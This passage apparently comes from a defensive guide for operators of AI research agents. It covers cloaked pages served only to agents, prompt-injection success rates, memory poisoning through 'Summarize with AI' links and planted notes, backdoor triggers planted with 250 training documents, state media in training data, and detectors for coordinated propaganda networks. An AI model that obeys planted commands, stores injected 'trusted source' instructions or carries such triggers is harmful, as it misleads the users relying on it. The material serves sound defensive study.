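The 10% estimate applies only if the planted text is already on the page and stays there. The researchers did not model moderation, and a moderator might delete a planted comment within minutes. But one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the more institutionalised Reddit communities moderate themselves much more, while others consistently upvote sources with low credibility. It is therefore worth recording how actively each page on the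 watch list is moderated and giving the neglected ones more attention.

The study is also a snapshot of search results. Search engines take time to pick up a change to a page, and they may stop returning old pages. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how quickly the set of recurring pages changes, so their data don't show whether an operator should repeat the count weekly or quarterly. Saving a copy of each watched page makes the next check easier, because the operator can see what someone has added since.

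A watch list does not stop an attack. The researchers also tried blocking user-generated pages, screening retrieved text and comparing finished reports, but concluded that none of these stopped the attack without making the reports worse.

### Pages that look different to an agent

A person who opens a watched page in a browser may not see what the agent saw, because a site can serve different content according to the visitor's identity. *A Whole New World*, a 2025 paper on web pages that only AI agents can see, calls this cloaking. Search engines have dealt with cloaking for two decades. A person who clicks on a misleading search result at least reaches the real page, whereas someone who asks an agent may never open it.

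Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how common this is by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2026, both as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the names that AI agents give when they request a page. About 4,700 sites allowed a usable comparison. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone, got the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on the other 21%.

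Most of the altered pages seem to have an innocent explanation. Many sites send a simpler version to any visitor that is not a browser, and a made-up research bot also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. The researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added a preamble for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text. It did not show that text to browsers or to a visitor using the name of Google's search crawler.

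These counts are a minimum for the sites tested. A site built to deceive agents would probably not be among the 10,000 most popular. The researchers also compared only text, so they would have missed a changed image.

Refusals are much more common, and they affect answers too. Chen and colleagues gave six open models either the normal page or the block page that an agent had received, and asked them to summarise the page and say what the site offered. The block page nearly always changed the answer in a way that mattered to the user. A refusal can also leave an agent with weaker evidence. Reddit blocks the simple requests made by the three agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, so by default these agents see only the short search snippet instead of the page itself.

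Operators who build their own agents can expect more refusals than big companies get. When researchers requested pages using the name of Anthropic's page-fetching software, some sites refused. Anthropic's actual software received 77% of the refused pages, apparently because it could prove where it came from. Refusals are also hard to predict from a site's robots.txt file, which states which automated visitors the site allows. In 88% of cases where a site refused an agent fetching a page for a user, the file did not ban that agent.

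Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. Because advertisements, headlines and timestamps change between visits, a single uncalibrated comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. The researchers therefore loaded each page three times as a browser to learn how much it normally varies, and counted only larger differences. This cut false alarms to 0.9% of sites, and the method still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages.

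Some sites openly publish text for AI systems. The researchers found an llms.txt file, like the one on the Hanover Institute's site, on 17% of the domains they checked. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions on how models should describe the site, which of its pages they should prefer over outside sources, or which of its products they should recommend. Every model they tested was more likely to do what such instructions asked when they were present, even if it had been told to treat retrieved text as untrusted. If an agent reads these files, they belong on the watch list, since they can influence an answer even when every visible page on the site is accurate.

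### Hidden instructions and current models

Zhang and colleagues planted recommendations, which are claims. A watched page can also carry commands, which the best models have become much better at resisting. Anthropic has pointed out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browsing agent loads could contain a command.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often attacks succeed when agents encounter malicious commands while browsing. Professional testers wrote the attacks against an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic reused them in 110 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do.

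Anthropic's software hands some requests to an older Claude model when a safety filter flags them, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks worked against that older model. An operator who relies on a published attack success rate should therefore find out which model answers the requests.

Some developers' models resist hidden commands much better than others. The security company Gray Swan tests models with commands hidden in coding, tool-use and desktop tasks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. An operator can therefore reduce the risk from hidden commands considerably by choosing a more resistant model.

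Resistance to attacks improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat reported that in a February test on graphical interfaces without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In September's desktop test, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks against Fable 5.1 and succeeded at least once on only two of the tasks. The attacking software may have changed between the tests, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

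Low attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks can still mislead, as Anthropic warns. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed which filters were running. Adaptive attackers succeed more often. One that had trained on the same coding tasks used in the test succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13% with additional checks on incoming text. Few real attackers could practise on a copy of their target, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

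Published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model has its own system card, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews its section on prompt injection, among others, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An operator should look up the rate for the exact model and safeguards in use, and check whether the test involved web pages or another kind of task.

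## Checking an agent's memory and training data

Deleting a planted comment from a web page does not remove its claim from the memory of an agent that saved it or from a model trained on it. An operator can usually read an agent's memory. Training data is harder to check, because most operators use models that another company trained and must rely on what researchers and developers publish.

### How planted content gets through memory

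Memory poisoning means getting false or biased material into an agent's saved notes. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three steps, all of which must succeed: the agent writes the content to memory, retrieves it in a later session, and uses it. Suppose an agent reads a page that names the wrong server as the official source of a program, and saves this as an installation note. The note has no effect until someone asks for help installing the program. Even then, the memory system may not retrieve it, or the agent may prefer other evidence.

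Agents usually summarise or rewrite a text before saving it, so an operator who searches the memory for the exact words of a suspicious page may find nothing. The summary can also omit the source, so that "a forum user recommends this server" becomes "use this server". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that an agent may then credit the claim to the wrong source.

The remedy is to record the origin of each note when the agent writes it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it, and any later changes. The existing system *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores the name of the agent that wrote each note, so an operator can isolate everything that agent wrote. This helps if the whole agent is suspect, but if the agent read one bad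 page among hundreds of good ones, the operator also needs the page's address.

An operator can check retrieval by running typical user questions and listing the notes that come back. To check whether a suspicious note affects the answers, the operator can ask the same question several times with the note in place and several times without it. A false note may be present without having changed any answers. Even a week of correct answers doesn't prove that the memory is clean, because users may not have asked the relevant question yet.

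### Microsoft's "AI Recommendation Poisoning"

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favorable instructions in AI assistants' memories. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's message, the assistant has less reason to distrust it than to distrust a command hidden in a web page.

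Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts were written to store entire passages of advertising copy. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add one to its site.

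These numbers count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, so the attack success rate can't be calculated from its report. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

Microsoft advises users to check where an AI link leads before clicking, review their assistant's saved memories, and delete any they do not remember creating. Someone who has clicked a suspicious link may want to clear the assistant's memory completely. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is a weaker check because the explanation may leave out the saved memory that influenced the recommendation.

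Microsoft published searches that security teams can run on emails, Teams messages and click records to find links to AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A match means that someone received or clicked such a link, so the next step is to check that person's saved memories. Some matches will be harmless, since people also share prompts that ask for citations, and Microsoft gives no false positive rate.

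### Screening notes before the agent saves them

Like Rai's detector, a search for words such as "remember" misses false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much damage false statements do in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions whose answers appear in a long conversation history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. For example, if a user had 20 playlists, the planted exchanges gave the number as 15.

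The 360 planted notes made up only about 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A planted note ranked first among the retrieved notes for every question. Karunanidhi describes this as the weakest attack of its kind, since nobody refined the notes to work better against the system. But the model that wrote them had the exact question and the right answer, and real attackers usually have to guess what people will ask.

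Aegis screens each note before saving it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, uses rules to spot commands, and can ask a language model for a verdict. At its best setting, the screen caught 83.2% of the hidden commands in a standard test set, but it stopped none of the 360 false statements.

The version with the language model caught 83.2% of the hidden commands and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences that contain suspicious words, which is still low. The paper's abstract pairs that detection rate with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which comes from a version that lacks the language model and caught only 62% of the commands.

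A screen could reject "you have 15 playlists" only if it had another source for the right number. For some facts, such as prices or telephone numbers, an operator can check a new note against the company's own records.

### Ranking notes by where they came from

Aegis also labels each note by the channel it arrived through. The user's own conversations count as internal, and web pages and tool results count as untrusted. When it retrieves notes, it gives each one a score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the original formula was:

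score = 0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust

Trust is 0.7 for an internal note and 0 for an untrusted one. Trust has a weight of 0.15, so the internal note scores 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 higher. Similarity has a weight of 0.60, so an untrusted note can offset this if its similarity is 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The planted notes reused the wording of the questions, and their similarity was 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence's, so the defence made no measurable difference.

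Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. An untrusted note now needed a similarity advantage of 0.544, which the planted notes did not have. Two further tests changed which notes carried the untrusted label. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

| Notes labelled untrusted | No trust weighting | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
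|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notes only | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Planted notes and many harmless, irrelevant ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| The notes with the right answers; no attack | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% figure overstates how well the defence works, because the system also discarded irrelevant notes that might have distracted the model. In the last test, it discarded the only evidence it had. The agent nearly always admitted that it did not know, which is better than giving a false answer but makes the memory useless. Few real systems would discard all their evidence, but Karunanidhi estimates that a system that received 10% of its evidence through untrusted channels would lose the ability to answer about 10% of its answerable questions. A research agent that learns mostly from the web could lose far more.

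Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved notes can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores. The limit would stop planted notes from filling the list and still leave room for genuine evidence from the web. Nobody has tested this in Aegis, and it depends on each note being labelled with the correct source. When an agent summarises a web page, a poorly designed system may label the summary as the agent's own work and trust it. Karunanidhi cites Louck, who argues that a system must record a note's origin when it first writes the note and keep that record through every later summary.

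### Why an unlogged memory read cannot be traced

Investigators benefit from good labels only if they can tell which notes the agent read. Agents read their memory in two main ways. In some systems, the model calls a tool to retrieve a note, and the log records the call. In others, the surrounding software picks relevant notes and adds them to the prompt before the model starts. A log that records only the model's tool calls omits these notes.

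Suppose such an agent emails a document to the wrong person. The log shows only the user's request and the email, so it would look the same whether the agent had read a planted note, misunderstood the user or invented the address. Searching the memory later may turn up a suspicious note, but cannot show whether that note was in the prompt when the agent sent the email. Better analysis of the log would not help, because the log does not record what else was in the prompt.

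*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested this with planted notes that told agents to send material to an outsider. When the agents could get the outsider's address only through a memory tool, the log showed a memory read followed by a message or a shared document in all 289 successful attacks. When the software supplied the instruction instead, this sequence did not appear. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks with the memory tool and in none of the 141 without it.

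Leong also tried to turn this trail into an alarm, but it failed because a harmless agent leaves the same trail when it looks up a colleague's address before writing an email. In a test of 13 models, the false positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at least 96 of every 100 alarms would be false. Flagging emails to outside addresses did no better, since it flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test. An alarm that required both signs still flagged 45% of them.

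Leong's classifier seemed to do much better in an early test, reaching an AUROC of 0.99, but it was separating successful attacks from failed ones, and the data included no ordinary sessions. An earlier version of the paper recommended the trail as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

Memory reads are still worth recording as evidence, though not as an alarm. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs, already has a separate record type for retrieval, so operators can log the notes that software adds to a prompt. A useful record would include the question, the notes retrieved and their exact text at the time, since the agent may rewrite them later.

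If the logs are missing or an attacker controlled them, the investigator may have only the final contents of the memory. *MemMark* (2026) describes a watermark for this situation. The memory system leaves a hidden pattern in the choices it makes when updating the notes, and someone with the key can later check the surviving copy for that pattern. The operator has to install the watermark before the incident.

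### State media in training data

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers study open collections of web pages that resemble it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched two of these collections for state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages, counting an article again each time a new web crawl captured it.

State media's share of the pages depends heavily on the language. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages.

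In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked the crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, so outlets such as those of the US Agency for Global Media, which counted as independent until 2025, are treated as controlled throughout. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

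Counting websites misses state media text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocks those sites would keep most of the copied text.

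### How much state media changes a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media in training data could make a model's answers more favourable to a government by giving an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

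Commercial models show a similar pattern. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and human judges compared the answers without knowing which was which. The judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with about 50% for other questions. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that their training data included those phrases. The researchers later repeated parts of the study on newer models and got similar results.

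Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own. Nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model without the state media and compare it with the original. Together, the studies are still strong evidence that state media affects models. They do not show that governments planned this, and the researchers think the influence so far has probably been unintentional.

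State media can also affect a model that reads it only during a task. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country various disputed territories belonged to. Retrieving state media made the answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and more in 2. When the models read articles from all the countries involved, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least. An operator therefore cannot assume that giving an agent every side's propaganda will make its answers accurate.

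### What 250 documents can and cannot do

State media influences models through very large numbers of articles, but a deliberate attack may need far fewer, depending on its aim. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch on data that included planted documents. Each of these contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not.

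The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

This does not show that 250 web pages can make a model believe a false account of what caused a war, or that one company's products are the best. The trigger was a phrase with almost no other use, so nothing else in the data taught the model a different response to it. Pages that promote a false belief have to counteract the other text on the subject, and a larger training set usually contains more of that text. The model must also express the belief when people ask about the subject in many different ways,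 whereas the trigger only has to work for one phrase. False beliefs about obscure subjects may be easier to plant because there is less text to contradict them.

Souly and colleagues say they do not know whether more complex behaviour requires more documents. They got similar results with two other triggers, one that switched the model from English to German and one that made a model answer harmful requests after fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected examples). But further training on clean text gradually weakened the language trigger. They did not test whether triggers planted in the original training data survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

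A planted preference needs a different test from a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for the names of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. An operator can run the same test on any model whose probabilities they can see. A preference for one name doesn't prove an attack, since ordinary news coverage could also cause it.

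### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove suspicious text before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, first examined the 300 most common websites in each language. They blocked unsafe and low-quality sites, as well as sites blacklisted for Russian propaganda, including some that Latvia's media regulator has banned. They also removed repeated text, mostly within one language at a time. Removing repeats this way would catch many exact copies of an article, but not its machine translations, which the Pravda network also publishes.

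Strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material remained after the blocking, so the developers used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by the words they contained. They deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

This method catches propaganda on sites that no blacklist includes, but because it filters by subject rather than accuracy, it would also delete a careful Russian history of the war or a Russian journalist's criticism of it. The tests of the finished model cover grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they do not measure whether the filter made the model's political answers more accurate. An operator choosing a model can ask the developer which subjects it filtered out, and may want the agent to rely more on retrieved sources for those subjects.

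Filters that judge documents one at a time can also miss the way documents work in combination. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that sometimes failed to create a working trigger. When they mixed in clean examples of the same task, the same poisoned examples created a reliable trigger. The model learned which feature was the trigger from the contrast between the clean and poisoned examples. A company that fine-tunes its own model should therefore test the finished model as well as screen the data.

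## Judging a source and the network behind it

The blacklists Tilde used to filter its training data cover only sites that someone has already investigated. To judge an unfamiliar site, an investigator has to find out whether it is what it claims to be and whether the sites that repeat its claims are independent of it. Much of the evidence is public, but most of it also has innocent explanations.

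| Signal | What it can show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recent registration, hidden owner | The site has no long record, whatever it claims | Every genuine site was new once, and many owners keep their details private |
| Very high publication rate | Software produces most of the pages | Honest news aggregators also publish automatically |
| Missing or false authors | A false author shows deception; a missing one shows little | Writers who fear harassment may stay anonymous |
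| Copied text | The site did not do the work it presents as its own | Publishers license and reprint articles |
| Translation traces | Someone first wrote the text in another language | Many honest authors work in a second language |
| Shared hosting | One operator may run several sites | Unrelated customers of a hosting company share servers |
| Synchronised timing | Several accounts may follow one schedule | Everyone reacts to the same news |
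| Repeated wording | The texts have a common origin | Outlets reuse press releases and agency reports |

The signals are more convincing together. The Pravda network's rapid publishing suggests automation but does not identify an operator, while its shared servers and page templates connect the sites to each other.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, whose operators used the chatbot to write social media posts promoting the institute. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, where most got few views. OpenAI does not suggest that the operators were trying to reach AI agents, but an agent researching migration,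 for example, could have found the institute's website.

The site dates from February 2025. By July 2026 it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, which is unusual for such a new institute. Investigators can check this kind of claim by asking the people named. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the site listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's own organisation, and that none of them had heard of the site. The site also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute answered the press coverage with a heated, unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial. The site names no founder or leader.

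OpenAI also examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. One was a Migration Policy Institute article by Kate Hooper and two co-authors. The Burke site credited it to "Kate Howell" and used the photograph of a real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. An automated check can find such cases by searching for other pages with the same text and comparing the authors' names and the dates. The dates are necessary because matching text alone does not show who copied whom.

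The copied articles were genuine research, and the propaganda was elsewhere on the site. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably, along with hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. A tool that removed only the copied articles would have left the propaganda in place. The false authors are a reason to distrust the whole site, including the material that was not copied.

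One article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the country's "traffic-light coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The mistake suggests that the article was machine-translated from a Slavic original, but it does not show who wrote the original or for whom. Such mistakes are also becoming a less useful signal. Brandt notes that the operators used AI to promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that exposed earlier campaigns.

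The link to Russia came mainly from OpenAI's records. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Someone with access only to the website could have proved that the institute misrepresented its authors, but probably could not have identified who ran it. Even OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

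Some fronts publish original material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank that Russian operatives appear to have controlled. Its local employees wrote most of its material and apparently did not know who they were working for, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). A check for copied text would have found little, so it would have been more useful to look into the center's leader, "Mia Clark", whom the operatives had invented.

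### Finding channels that act together

To find coordinated accounts or channels, investigators compare them in pairs. They link two that share web addresses, post similar text or post at the same moments more often than chance would explain. Then they look for groups in which most members have strong links to the others. A single link is weak evidence of coordination, since two newspapers often carry the same news agency report.

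Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested five detectors of this kind on Telegram, where channels broadcast messages to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran. Four of the detectors measured the link between two channels like this:

link strength = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

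Two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matching pairs have a link strength of 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. Two large news channels with 2,000 posts each and 60 matching pairs have a link strength of only 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03. Without this correction for post count, the large channels ranked highest, because they cover the same events and so publish many similar posts. Each channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest links.

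Such a detector is hard to test because nobody knows which real channels are coordinated. Researchers often use accounts that platforms have removed as examples of coordination, but this favours the kinds of campaign that platforms already catch. Antonakaki and Ioannidis instead added invented campaigns to their copy of the real Telegram data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. A language model wrote the messages for 5, 10 or 20 new channels, which mixed ordinary posts with posts promoting a fictional claim. None of these messages were posted on Telegram.

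The simplest detectors each worked on only one kind of campaign. The search for identical text found every channel that copied and pasted, but did no better than guessing when the channels used their own words. The timing detector had an AUROC of at least 0.95 when all the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. A shared web address fully exposed a campaign, but many campaigns had none.

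A detector that compared meaning worked much better. It used multilingual embeddings, so it could match an English post with a Russian one. When each campaign channel promoted the claim four times a day, the AUROC was 1.00, even with half the channels writing in English and half in Russian.

With one post a day and a vaguer claim, the AUROC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on how the model had written the posts. But on average, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. An AUROC of 0.94 means that about 6% of ordinary channels, or about 12 of the 195, outscore a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten. An investigator who read only those ten channels could miss the campaign.

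The researchers also tried a wholly simulated background, in which a language model wrote the posts for 100 of the channels. There the meaning detector's AUROC fell to about 0.6, even for a type of campaign that it had detected perfectly in the real data. The campaign channels posted more ordinary messages in this test, which hid them somewhat, but the bigger problem was that the simulated channels wrote so much alike. The detector gave a typical simulated channel a score about 40 times that of a real one. A test on simulated data can therefore make a good detector look much worse than it is. Detection could also get harder on real platforms if more people write with AI and their posts become more alike.

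The results for the real background are more relevant to an operator, but the campaigns were still artificial. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations may use old accounts and human writers. The method also needs far more posts from each source than the few passages an agent retrieves for one question.

### Why a blocklist misses most propaganda

An operator can block a propaganda site once investigators have identified it. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how effective this is. In January 2024, they searched Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo for 20 claims common in Russian propaganda, using both slanted and neutral wording. Trained coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages, in nine languages, and judged that 388 (18%) supported the claim being searched.

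The study scores each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that support the claim) and recall (the share of supporting pages that the method flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 for a perfect method and low if either is low. A blocklist of known propaganda sites, merged from four public sources, had a precision of 43% and a recall of 35%, so its F1 was 0.39. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a method that never flagged anything would classify 82% of the pages correctly.

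| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.39 |
| Classifiers trained on the coders' labels | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano, a small language model | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, reading English translations | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the original languages | 0.73 |

A longer blocklist would not solve the problem, because 69% of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe instead. An operator who blocked *taz* because of it would lose the rest of the newspaper's reporting. The blocklist's performance also varied by language, with an F1 of 0.64 for Russian pages and 0.07 for German ones.

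The trained classifiers had few supporting pages to learn from and processed only the beginning of each page. The language models processed much more text, but the smaller ones often misclassified pages about a claim as supporting it. For example, an article can report that Russia accuses Western media of censorship without making the accusation itself. The researchers suggest prompting the model to quote the passage that supports the claim before classifying the page, though they have not tested this.

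GPT-5.4 still makes too many mistakes to decide alone. On the translated pages, 27% of its flags were wrong and it missed 31% of the supporting pages. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the human coders agreed only moderately. A third person had to settle 25% of the pages on whether Russia's economy was stable and able to prosper under sanctions, but only 5% of those on whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Newer models may score higher, but people would still disagree about some of the labels used to score them.

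### Invented journalists in real outlets

The *taz* commentary repeated a claim that Russia also promotes, but nothing suggests that Russia placed it there. Operators can also get their own articles into real outlets. In the Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors.

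OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The known audience was again human, but an agent that judges articles by their outlet's reputation would have trusted these too. A blocklist would not have helped, because the outlets were real.

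One invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without prior staff review. A reputation score for the whole domain would treat such a post like a staff article. An operator can avoid this by scoring the community section separately. Separate scores would not have helped with Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that itself published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. It has since removed their author pages.

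For articles like these, the operator has to check the author as well as the outlet. A social media profile is poor evidence that an author exists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the people behind the articles had created Facebook, Instagram and X accounts for their invented journalists. A photograph can be more revealing. "Ervin B. Hoskins" wrote a column for the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly, and OpenAI's image checker identified the author's photograph as made with OpenAI's tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*.

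Names can also link one campaign to another. Iran Journal notes that "Michael Harrison", another of the seven, had already drawn attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. An operator who had kept a list of exposed names could have flagged the later articles for review. Blocking them automatically would be a mistake, because a real journalist may have the same name.

Sometimes an outlet publishes a clue to who is behind an article. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes articles that ChatGPT users, probably in China, had placed on Latin American news sites. Some of the sites connected the named author to a Chinese company. An agent that kept only the outlet's name and the article's text would lose that information.

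### The risk of mislabelling partisan and state-funded speech

A false accusation can do harm, and many of the signals also appear in ordinary political activity. Members of a campaign group share links and slogans, and supporters of a government often repeat its arguments without taking orders from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of activities, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

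False alarms can also fall more heavily on one political side. For the hardest quiet campaign in TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels. At that setting, it also flagged 16.6% of the real channels, including 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording instead flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones during the June war. The data included only eight Israeli channels, so their percentages are rough. Some of the flagged channels may also be coordinated, since nobody knows which real channels are. But an agent that ignored every flagged channel would have lost many of its pro-Iranian sources with the first detector and most of its Israeli sources with the second.

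A successful campaign makes the problem worse, because the people it persuades start to resemble its members. In TeleTwin's simulation, some ordinary channels restated the campaign's claim in their own words, and the meaning detector flagged many of them. The Social Research Center's employees in Latin America also took part in an operation without knowing it. An investigator may be right to distrust the center's reports but still have no grounds to accuse the people who wrote them.

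State funding does not prove deception either. Independent public broadcasters take public money, and the Hanover Institute declares its funder.

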